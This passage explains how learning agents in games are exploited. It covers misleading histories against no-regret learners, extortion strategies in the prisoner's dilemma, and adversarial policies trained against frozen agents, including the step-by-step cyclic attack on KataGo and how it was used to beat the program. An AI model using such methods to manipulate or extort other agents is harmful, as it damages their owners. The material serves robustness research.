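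The earlier game with a commitment value of 3.5 shows why. In that game, simultaneous play gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. Suppose the leader plays Bottom 60% of the time against a no-regret learner. Each time the learner plays Left, it gives up 0.2 on average. If its regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, it has played Left at most about 500 times. Even if it plays Left that often, the leader averages 1.4 in those rounds and 3.4 in the other 9,500, or 3.3 overall. The learner averages about 0.6.

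In some settings, the attacker cannot beat the commitment value in the long run. In a zero-sum game against a no-regret learner, the attacker's average payoff can exceed the game's value by at most the learner's average regret. Deng and colleagues proved that the attacker is also limited to the commitment value in any game where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, because the gain from swapping both actions equals the sum of the gains from swapping each one alone.

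### Building a misleading history

A mean-based learner with three actions can lose more. Deng and colleagues proved this with the game below, except that their version has a vanishingly small payoff in place of 0.1. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker profits only in the bottom right cell. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half of the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the attacker loses 2 a round. If it commits to playing Bottom half of the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The commitment value is therefore 0.

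Now the attacker plays 1,000 rounds against a simple learner that always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far and breaks ties in the attacker's favour. Mean-based no-regret learners randomize a little but behave nearly the same way here.

For the first 500 rounds, the attacker plays Top and earns nothing, while the learner plays Left and earns 0.1 a round. Mid would have lost the learner a point in every round, so its total falls to −500. Mid would hurt the attacker most once the attacker switches to Bottom, but the learner's records now count heavily against Mid.

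For the last 500 rounds, the attacker plays Bottom. Left now loses a point a round, so its 50-point lead is gone after 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, whose total is 0. Mid would now earn a point a round, but its total is still −450, so it needs the remaining 450 rounds to catch up. Until then, the attacker collects 2 points a round.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next action | Attacker's winnings |
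|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (game over) | 900 |

The attacker averages 0.9 points a round in a game whose commitment value is 0. It could win ten times as much in a game ten times as long, but it has to know roughly when the game will end. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would overtake the learner's other options, and the attacker would lose 2 points a round.

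The learner finishes with 0 points. The best single action would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret, and an owner who monitored only regret would see nothing wrong. The learner's swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned a point in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right.

### Why low swap regret limits the loss

A no-swap-regret learner can't make this mistake for long. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has low swap regret, every action it plays often, including Right, must be close to the best reply to the attacker's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner played that action. In each group, the attacker therefore earns about what it would get by committing to its average behaviour in that group, which by definition is no more than the commitment value.

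Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that a learner needs low swap regret to hold an attacker to the commitment value. For any learner that can incur a swap regret of $R$, they construct a game in which an attacker earns $R/2$ more in total than the commitment value would give it. If the learner has 10 actions in this game, the attacker has $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A learner with high swap regret is therefore exploitable in some game, but perhaps not in the one its owner cares about. The standard guarantee for swap regret is also weaker than the one for ordinary regret, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of actions.

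Learners are harder to protect when they have private information. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, a common format in online advertising. If the item's value to the learner is fixed and everyone knows it, a rival bidder cannot earn more than the commitment value, even against a mean-based learner. If that value varies from round to round and only the learner knows it, the rival can earn much more than the commitment value in some auctions.

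Mansour and colleagues found games in which running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possible value does not prevent exploitation. They proved that a stronger condition, low polytope swap regret, is enough. Rubinstein and Zhao then showed that a learner needs this condition to be safe in all such games, as long as none of the possible values is extremely rare.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

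Some learners adjust their whole policy towards whatever earns more over many days, instead of comparing single actions. Such a learner can discover that keeping prices high earns more against tit-for-tat, which a no-regret learner misses. Press and Dyson (2012) found a way to exploit this kind of learner in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

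The coffee stalls show how the method works. Whatever the other stall does, a stall that charges the high price instead of the low one gives up 30 euros that day and adds 50 euros to the other's earnings. Let $p$ be the share of days on which the program charges the high price, and $r$ the rival's share. Their average daily earnings are

$$\text{program} = 40 + 50r - 30p, \qquad \text{rival} = 40 + 50p - 30r$$

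Suppose the rival adopts the following rule. The day after the program charges the high price, the rival charges it with probability 7/9. The day after the program charges the low price, the rival always does the same. In the long run $r = 7p/9$, whatever pattern the program follows, and so

$$\text{program} = 40 + \tfrac{80}{9}p, \qquad \text{rival} = 40 + \tfrac{80}{3}p$$

The rival's gain over 40 euros is always three times the program's. The program can change both gains through $p$, but not their ratio.

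Now suppose the program tries small changes to its policy and keeps those that raise its average earnings. Each increase in $p$ raises them, so the program ends up charging the high price every day. It then earns 48.9 euros a day, while the rival earns 66.7. If both stalls had kept their prices high, the program would have earned 60.

Press and Dyson simulated a learner of this kind in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. The extortioner demanded a gain over the mutual-defection payoff five times as large as the learner's. In all ten runs they plotted, the learner reached full cooperation, which gave the extortioner 3.94 a round on average and the learner 1.59. They did not have a proof that every learner of this type must reach full cooperation.

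Press and Dyson's general argument covers repeated games in which each player has two actions. If both players react only to the previous round, the long-run average of any weighted sum of their scores depends on a determinant, a single number calculated from a square array of numbers. One column of the array depends only on one player's action probabilities. That player can often choose them so that the column is a multiple of another, which makes the determinant zero and fixes a linear relation between the scores. Press and Dyson therefore call these strategies zero-determinant. The opponent cannot escape the relation by remembering more rounds.

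Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score. For example, if a rival charges the high price with probability 0.8 after the program charges the high price, and with probability 0.2 after it charges the low price, the program averages 50 euros whatever it does.

### Why extortion fails against a permanent defector

A program that always charges the low price has $p = 0$, so both stalls earn 40 euros. An extortioner takes a share of the gains from cooperation, and a program that always defects produces none. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) points out that fixed tit-for-tat also ends up in mutual defection with an extortioner. The no-regret learner gives the extortioner almost nothing either, because it learns to charge the low price. All three miss out on the extra 8.9 euros a day they would each earn by giving in.

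Whether a learner should refuse extortion depends on whether the extortioner can change its strategy. According to Press and Dyson, an extortioner facing a simple learner can set its strategy and "go to lunch", and refusing then only lowers the learner's payoff. If the extortioner is watching and could settle for less, the situation resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

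Experiments with people fit this account. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* later reported that extortioners earned more than generous players when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. By the end, more than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may have given in because they didn't expect a computer to relent, though the longer game also gave them more time to learn.

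The victim can also keep its strategy fixed while the extortioner adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) identified fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. Suppose the coffee program always charges the high price after the rival does, and also charges it after 20% of the rival's low prices. The rival then averages 53.3 euros a day if it demands five times the program's gain, 54.1 if it demands three times, and 60 if it plays tit-for-tat. A rival that adapts to raise its own earnings will therefore move towards an equal split. This does not deter an attacker that wants to hurt the program.

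### When extortion spreads

Biologists and game theorists objected to the claim that these strategies dominate "evolutionary" opponents. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak replied that evolution happens to populations, and that Press and Dyson's opponents "don't evolve but adapt". As a successful strategy becomes more common, it meets copies of itself more often. If other coffee stalls copied the extortionate rule, any two competing with each other would end up charging low prices and earning 40 euros a day.

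Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, used the common payoffs to analyze a strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2. The strategy beats Pavlov in every match, averaging about 2.45 to Pavlov's 2, but it earns only 2 against its own copies, while Pavlov earns 3 against its own. In their calculations, Pavlov drove the strategy to extinction whatever the starting proportions. A strategy that recognizes its own copies and cooperates with them can survive, but Adami and Hintze expect opponents to evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

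Tournaments show a similar difference between winning matches and earning points. Shulman describes a tournament in which an extortionate strategy won more matches than any other strategy except permanent defection. It came second to last in total points, next to permanent defection.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours generous zero-determinant strategies over extortionate ones. A generous strategy cooperates fully with other cooperators and, when cooperation breaks down, loses more than its opponent. In simulated populations where players copied successful strategies, extortion gave way to generosity. When any strategy based on the previous round could appear, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

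These replies limit how far extortion can spread, but an extortioner that meets an adapting program one-on-one still takes most of the gains, even if it would do badly among copies of itself. Extortion is also an early example of opponent shaping, which means acting to influence how another agent's learning changes its policy. Researchers have since tested opponent shaping with trained agents.

### How hard it is to find an attack on a learner

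An attacker facing a fixed policy has a standard one-player problem, but an attacker facing a learner has to plan a whole sequence of actions, because each one also changes what the learner does later. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) shows that a good plan can be very hard to compute, even for an attacker that knows all the payoffs and the learner's exact update rule. The paper turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, into a game against a learning algorithm called multiplicative weights. A fast method for finding near-optimal attacks would also find near-optimal tours. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists for games in general, and any efficient attacker will fall short of the optimum by a constant amount per round in some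 games.

The proof concerns only the best attack and uses games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Efficient methods exist for some simpler cases, such as games with two actions per player. An attacker can also settle for an attack that is good but not optimal. Playing a fixed commitment needs no long-range planning, and the attack in the three-action game required changing actions only once. Assos and colleagues note that the problem becomes easy when the learning rate is zero, because the learner then doesn't adapt.

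An attacker may also not know the learner's payoffs, and knowing only that the learner has low regret isn't enough to predict how it will react. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the attacker uses, some no-regret learner can keep the attacker from finding out which game they are playing, so in one of the two games the attacker falls short of the commitment value by a constant amount per round.

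The attacker can succeed if it knows more about the learner's update rule. It tries different actions and infers the learner's payoffs from how the learner's behaviour changes, then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for errors in those estimates. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works against a learner that has two actions and always moves towards the better one, and against a common type of gradual learner whose step sizes the attacker knows. Keeping the update rule secret therefore gives the learner's owner some protection, but many deployed learners use well-known rules.

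### The cost of learning in zero-sum games

In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied how much of a learner's regret an attacker can collect in a zero-sum game when the attacker knows the payoffs and the learner's update rule. The study covers a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights.

Matching pennies with a stake of one euro is a simple example. The attacker wins if the coins match, and it alternates between heads and tails. The learner uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.01, and keeps a total of what each side would have earned so far. Before each round of heads, the totals are level, so the learner shows each side with probability 0.5 and breaks even on average. After that round, the total for tails is 2 euros ahead, so the learner shows tails with probability 0.505. The attacker now shows tails too and wins one cent on average,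 and the totals are level again. Over 10,000 rounds, this costs the learner about 50 euros. With a step size of 0.1, it would cost about 500. Anyone looking for patterns would soon notice the alternation, but the learner misses it because it tracks only the totals.

A smaller step size reduces this loss but makes the learner slower to abandon any actions that are poor replies to the attacker's equilibrium policy. The attacker gains from this delay without changing its policy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that this gain is proportional to the number of poor actions divided by the step size. They also proved that an alternating attack works in most zero-sum games with random payoffs, with a gain proportional to the step size times the number of rounds. The learner does best with a step size that balances the two losses. Its total loss then grows with the square root of the number of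 rounds, so its average loss per round still falls towards zero.

In a zero-sum game, learning is therefore much safer than keeping a poor policy. The rock-heavy program from the previous section loses 2,500 euros over 10,000 rounds to an opponent who always plays paper. If it used multiplicative weights with a suitable step size, the standard regret bound would limit its expected loss to about 150 euros against any opponent. A fixed equilibrium policy would lose nothing on average. Outside zero-sum games, neither a fixed policy nor low regret always protects an agent, and the table shows how the risks differ.

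| Victim | What the attacker must know | What it can take | Does the loss stop? | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Nothing in advance, if it can play against the victim often enough | Whatever a best response earns | Not until the owner changes the policy | In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy with unpredictable randomization |
| No-regret learner in a zero-sum game | The payoffs and the update rule | At most the game's value plus the learner's regret | The average loss per round falls towards zero | Low regret already limits it |
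| Mean-based learner in other games | The payoffs, the type of learner and roughly how long the game will last | In some games, more than the commitment value | It can last for most of the game | Low swap regret, or a stronger condition if the learner has private information |
| No-swap-regret learner without private information | The learner's payoffs, or enough about its update rule to infer them | About the commitment value | The attacker can keep earning the commitment value, but not more | Low swap regret rules out only the excess |
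| Learner that raises its own long-run earnings in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | The payoffs | Most of the gains from cooperation | Not while the extortioner holds firm | Refusing to cooperate, or a fixed strategy that makes a fair split pay best |

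## Experiments with attackers trained against frozen opponents

Attacking an agent with a fixed policy is a one-player problem, but it could still be too hard to solve. A strong agent may have played millions of games against itself, which should have removed its obvious weaknesses. Researchers have tested whether less obvious ones remain by freezing strong agents and training attackers against them. Most of these attackers won, some with strategies that an ordinary opponent would have beaten easily.

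### Attacks on simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated robots in four two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shot with a kicker and a goalkeeper. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match in which the last player standing wins. The robots in these three games have human-like bodies. Sumo Ants has the same rules as Sumo Humans but uses four-legged robots.

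Another research group had trained the victims by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps and published the victims' weights. At each timestep, an agent receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. An opponent can therefore affect the victim's input only by moving.

The attacker practised against a frozen victim without access to the victim's weights. It learned by PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and its reward depended only on the result, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training lasted 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

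In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for the blocker that had trained alongside the runner. The 86% comes from the best of five training runs, so a single run might do worse. The attacker dropped to the ground, lay in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it. The attacker in Kick and Defend also won without standing up.

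An attacker in Sumo Humans loses as soon as it falls, so instead of lying down it learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The game's creators counted a fall before any contact as a draw, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss, so the attacker could win without touching its opponent.

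### The runner that could not see its attacker

The attacker might have won by getting in the runner's way, or because the runner's policy reacted badly to the attacker's position. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position and left its policy otherwise unchanged. The table shows how often each blocker won.

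| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the runner that could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it could not see a normal blocker, but it won 99% of games when it could not see the attacker. So the attacker's body hardly obstructed the runner, which had been losing because of how it reacted to what it saw. An ideal reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. A trained network may not have learned to do that, so an extra input can improve its ordinary performance and also give an attacker another way to influence it.

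A robot lying on the floor is an unusual opponent, and any unusual opponent might have confused the victims. To check this, Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, but as much as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, where the kicker can miss even an undefended goal. The attacker's results in Kick and Defend are therefore less striking.

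The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks, fitted a statistical model to the activity during games against a normal opponent, and used it to measure how typical the activity was against other opponents. The trained attacker produced the least typical activity, followed closely by the random opponent. Since the random opponent almost never won in three of the games, unusual activity alone does not explain the losses. The attacker had found particular positions that led the victim to choose bad actions.

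The attack was much less effective in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because an attacker controls fewer of the victim's inputs in that game. The positions of an ant's joints are described by 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid. However, they compared only two kinds of body, and a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so either difference could explain the result.

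### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The robot victims were not especially skilled, so a much stronger agent might not have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

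KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo usually searches ahead by trying out sequences of moves and evaluating the positions they lead to. The search is more thorough when it has more steps, called visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without any search, and that with more than 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

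This attacker had more access than the one in the robot games. It could run KataGo's network on any position it liked, although it could not see the weights. Anyone with a copy of a program has this kind of access. The attacker had its own network, which needed about one fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's, and it searched ahead as follows:

1. When it is the attacker's turn in an imagined sequence, the search favours moves that the attacker's own network rates highly or that it has not yet explored much.
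2. When it is KataGo's turn, the search runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a move from the probabilities it gives.
3. After 600 visits, the attacker chooses its real move, favouring the moves that the search explored most.

An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. An attacker that searched this way would miss the mistakes specific to KataGo. Predicting KataGo's moves from its neural network alone still underestimates KataGo, because the real program also searches before it moves. Wang and colleagues built a version that simulated this search too, but the full simulation multiplied the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

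The attacker's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a later version whenever the attacker won more than half of its games. Once the attacker could beat the newest version playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The gradual increase in difficulty gave the attacker wins to learn from, which the failed chess attacks by Timbers and colleagues may have lacked.

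The first weakness involved the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules that KataGo was trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones could not survive. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered over the rest of the board. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker then passed and won on points. Just before passing, KataGo estimated that it had a more than 99.5% chance of winning and would win by about 135 points, but it lost by 86 points on average.

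This attack beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. But the attack stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. A hand-written rule against passing too early also defeated it completely. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that explains the research to a wider audience, calls such exploits uninteresting. Wang and colleagues then added the rule to KataGo and trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

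### How the cyclic attack works

The new attack leads KataGo to build a ring of stones, which the attacker then captures:

1. The attacker places a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker starts to fill the ring's liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the stones around it or connecting it to another of its groups, but it plays elsewhere.
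5. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to win.

A Go expert on the team analyzed one game in detail. The attacker played poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and gradually surrounded the ring from move 74. At any point before move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before the capture.

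The table shows the results against KataGo without the extra rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

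Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which is still a large amount. A version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the rule about passing. Most of the computation went into KataGo's search during the training games, so training against a victim that searches for longer takes more computation.

Timbers and colleagues separately got a similar result against another program, a version of AlphaZero that plays Go. Their attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits this version plays at a level somewhere between the top 300 human players and slightly above the best.

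### Why self-play left the weakness in place

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network processes the board in layers, and in each layer information mostly travels only between neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network has to pass counts along the stones.

In a row of four stones with one liberty each, a count that starts at the left end is 1 when it reaches the second stone, 2 at the third and 3 at the fourth. Another count does the same from the right end. At any stone, the two counts plus that stone's own liberty give the correct total of 4. In a ring, a count has no end to stop at, so it can go round again and include the same liberties twice, which makes the ring appear much safer than it is.

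Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. He found that KataGo's error often disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits and compared the network's internal activity. A few parts of one late layer reacted strongly to whether the ring was complete, while the layer before it showed little difference.

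However, the type of network cannot be the whole explanation. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, reports that the cyclic attack also works against a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly.

The other part of Wu's explanation is that the training games contained too few rings. He estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A simple way of counting liberties therefore works almost all the time, and learning a more complicated one would hardly improve KataGo's results. When Wu added a small share of ring positions to the training games, the network began to judge those positions better.

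Self-play makes such a gap harder to close because both players share it. If one copy of KataGo builds a vulnerable ring, the other copy also rates it as safe and is unlikely to try to capture it. The first copy then wins or loses for other reasons, so the result doesn't train it to avoid such rings. Self-play removes the weaknesses that a player can already exploit in itself, so the remaining ones tend to be those that neither copy detects.

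Gleave and colleagues write that self-play can settle on a pair of policies that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would beat one of them. An attacker that starts from random weights does not start from the victim's way of playing, so it may find that different policy.

### Why beating the champion does not make the attacker strong

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, played the cyclic attacker twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play against it on a Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have led it to lose some games it could have won. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much.

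A novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. These results are non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors. A rating system such as Elo gives each player a single number and predicts results from the differences between those numbers, so no set of ratings can predict all three results. KataGo's rating is still a good guide to how it will do against ordinary players, but it doesn't predict that KataGo will lose to the attacker.

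The robots showed the same pattern. The attacker blocked far better than the normal opponent when the runner could see it, but far worse when the runner couldn't, so which blocker is better depends on the runner.

KataGo is at least a large exception to the argument, cited by Wang and colleagues, that games like Go become more transitive at higher levels of skill because strong players have fewer crude weaknesses. That argument had given researchers some reason to expect this problem to fade as agents improved. As the attacker improved against later versions of KataGo during training, it became worse at beating a very early, weak version. The team's Go expert suggests that the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones. KataGo seems to have lost this habit as it learned to play more efficiently.

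### Other programs, and people, can take part in the same attack

The attacker also played two strong programs that it had not trained against, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. It predicted their moves with KataGo's network, so its predictions were often wrong. These win rates are low, but a beginner would normally never beat either program. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team wrote that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human player would rank among the top 250.

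People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

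This makes the attack more practical than the amount of training behind it suggests. Pelrine had no access to the networks of the programs he played and needed few practice games. Someone could use extensive resources to find a weakness in a public program, and others could then exploit it in a private one with little effort. The method still takes some skill, though, and according to the essay, most of its readers probably couldn't carry it out.

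### Agents that look equally strong but are not equally safe

Studies published in 2026 compare the results of ordinary matches with those of attacks. One builds on *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024), a study of a program that plays collectible card games. ByteRL had beaten one of China's top ten players of the commercial game Hearthstone, but Haluška and Schmid found it highly exploitable in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions.

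Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated this attack on ByteRL, which chooses its actions without searching ahead, and then used it on a new agent. The new agent samples many possible sets of hidden cards, tries out plans for its turn and picks the plan with the best average result. The attacker trained against ByteRL passed a 90% win rate within 50 rounds of training and settled at 90.1%. The attacker trained against the new agent settled at 61.9%, although the new agent had won only 50.5% of its games against ByteRL.

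Rubin used different settings for the matches and the attacks, so 28 points is only a rough estimate of the difference in exploitability between equally strong agents. In the matches that ended almost level, the agent sampled 64 possible sets of hidden cards and did not know its opponent's deck. In the attack that settled at 61.9%, it sampled 16 sets and did know the deck. Knowing the deck raised its win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the agent under attack may have been somewhat stronger than ByteRL. A second attacker won 69.3% against a version that sampled 64 sets and knew the deck. Both versions were clearly harder to exploit than ByteRL.

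*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) made a cleaner comparison in a Pokémon battle game where both players choose their moves at the same time. Two versions of an agent used the same network and searched the same possibilities, but one selected its moves with counterfactual regret minimization, which approximates an equilibrium and therefore randomizes moves in a balanced way. The other used decoupled UCT, which picks each player's moves separately and can settle on predictable choices. The two versions were almost level over 2,048 games, with decoupled UCT winning 51.7%.

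Yu then tested both with local best response, the method that Lisý and Bowling used in poker, arguing that "only an adapting opponent tests the equilibrium". Local best response won 83.6% of games against decoupled UCT but only 49.6% against the version that approximates an equilibrium. This attacker was calculated rather than trained, and it had access to the agent's move probabilities and the hidden part of its team, so a real opponent would probably win less often against decoupled UCT.

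In the video game Street Fighter, better training methods improved match results much more than they reduced exploitability. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents from six training methods. One used only the game's built-in opponents, while the other five trained agents against each other. League training, the most elaborate method, added agents to exploit the main ones. Ding froze a top agent from each method and trained a new attacker against it. Averaged over three training runs, the attackers won between 88% and 100% of games against every agent.

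League training produced an agent for the left side of the screen with an Elo rating of 1682, compared with 1082 for the agent trained with the simplest of the five methods. A gap that large normally means the higher-rated player wins about 97% of games. Yet the trained attackers won 94% of games against the league-trained agent and 96% against the other. These results show that current training methods leave agents with large weaknesses in this game. However, none of these victims was close to superhuman, and the game's strongest built-in opponent could beat most of the agents in the comparison, so it remains unclear how exploitable a much stronger player would be.

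A better attacker might have won more of the games in these studies. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems with thousands of agents, reduces this problem by training three attackers with different methods and reporting the strongest. Rubin ran only one attack on each agent, so another attack might win more than 61.9%.

### How often an opponent finds such a weakness by accident

Researchers trained every attacker in these experiments to beat a particular victim. The results show that the weaknesses exist and how much effort it took to find them, but not how often an opponent with other aims would come across one.

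KataGo's history suggests that a tester might watch a program play ordinary opponents for years and never see its weaknesses. Many enthusiasts and professionals have used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. Wu writes that a notable large ring comes up only every few years in top professional games.

Other weaknesses are much easier to find. When it could pass early, an older version of KataGo without search lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. In Street Fighter, people beat Ding's agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. An agent with weaknesses like these could lose to opponents who have never studied it.

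Opponents that learn from experience can come to exploit a frozen agent without being told how. The robot attacker was rewarded only for winning, so its developers did not need to tell it to confuse the runner. Any learner that often meets the same frozen agent and gains from beating it has a similar incentive. Whether it finds a weakness depends partly on how many attempts it gets. The cyclic attacker needed about a million training games, which took only computation. A trader or a driver who loses money or risks a crash with every failed attempt could not make nearly as many, unless they could practise on a copy of the victim.

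## Experiments with victims that are retrained or keep learning

The robots and Go programs in these experiments never changed while attackers practised against them. An owner who learns of an attack can retrain the agent and release a new fixed version, or let the agent keep learning while it plays. If the owner releases a new fixed version, an attacker can practise against that one too. An agent that learns while it plays can change during an attack, but the attacker may be able to influence how it changes. Researchers have mostly studied these two responses separately, in different games and with different attackers.

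### Retraining a robot against its attacker

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix the robot runner that fell over when it saw a blocker lying on the ground. They continued its training with this attacker as its only opponent, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the retrained runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker, a common problem in neural networks known as catastrophic forgetting.

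They retrained another copy of the runner against both the attacker and the normal blocker, choosing one at random at the start of each game. This copy resisted the attacker about as well as the earlier one and kept most of its ordinary skill, though the normal blocker now won 57% of games, up from 48%.

The researchers then froze the two retrained runners and trained a new attacker against each. The new attackers won at least as often as the original attacker had before retraining, and they could also beat the original runner. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner instead of confusing it. Retraining seems to have fixed the runner's confusion, but it still lost most games to an attacker trained against it.

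### Training against many opponents

An agent that trains against only one attacker may learn too narrow a defense. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested training against many opponents in two simple zero-sum games. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. The main agent trained against up to 80 opponents, which differed only in their random starting weights and kept training against it in turn. The researchers then froze the main agent and trained new attackers against it.

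On average, attackers needed fewer than 15 million timesteps to outperform agents trained by self-play for 25 million timesteps. Attackers also eventually outperformed an agent trained with 80 opponents, on average, but they needed almost twice as many timesteps as against the self-play agents. This defence took 81 times as much computation as self-play, because each opponent trained for as long as the main agent.

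The results varied widely between training runs. Some self-play agents were hard to exploit, and attackers that trained for longer against self-play agents got worse on average. Agents trained with a group varied less in how well they resisted attack, so the method may be useful to an owner who can do only a few training runs.

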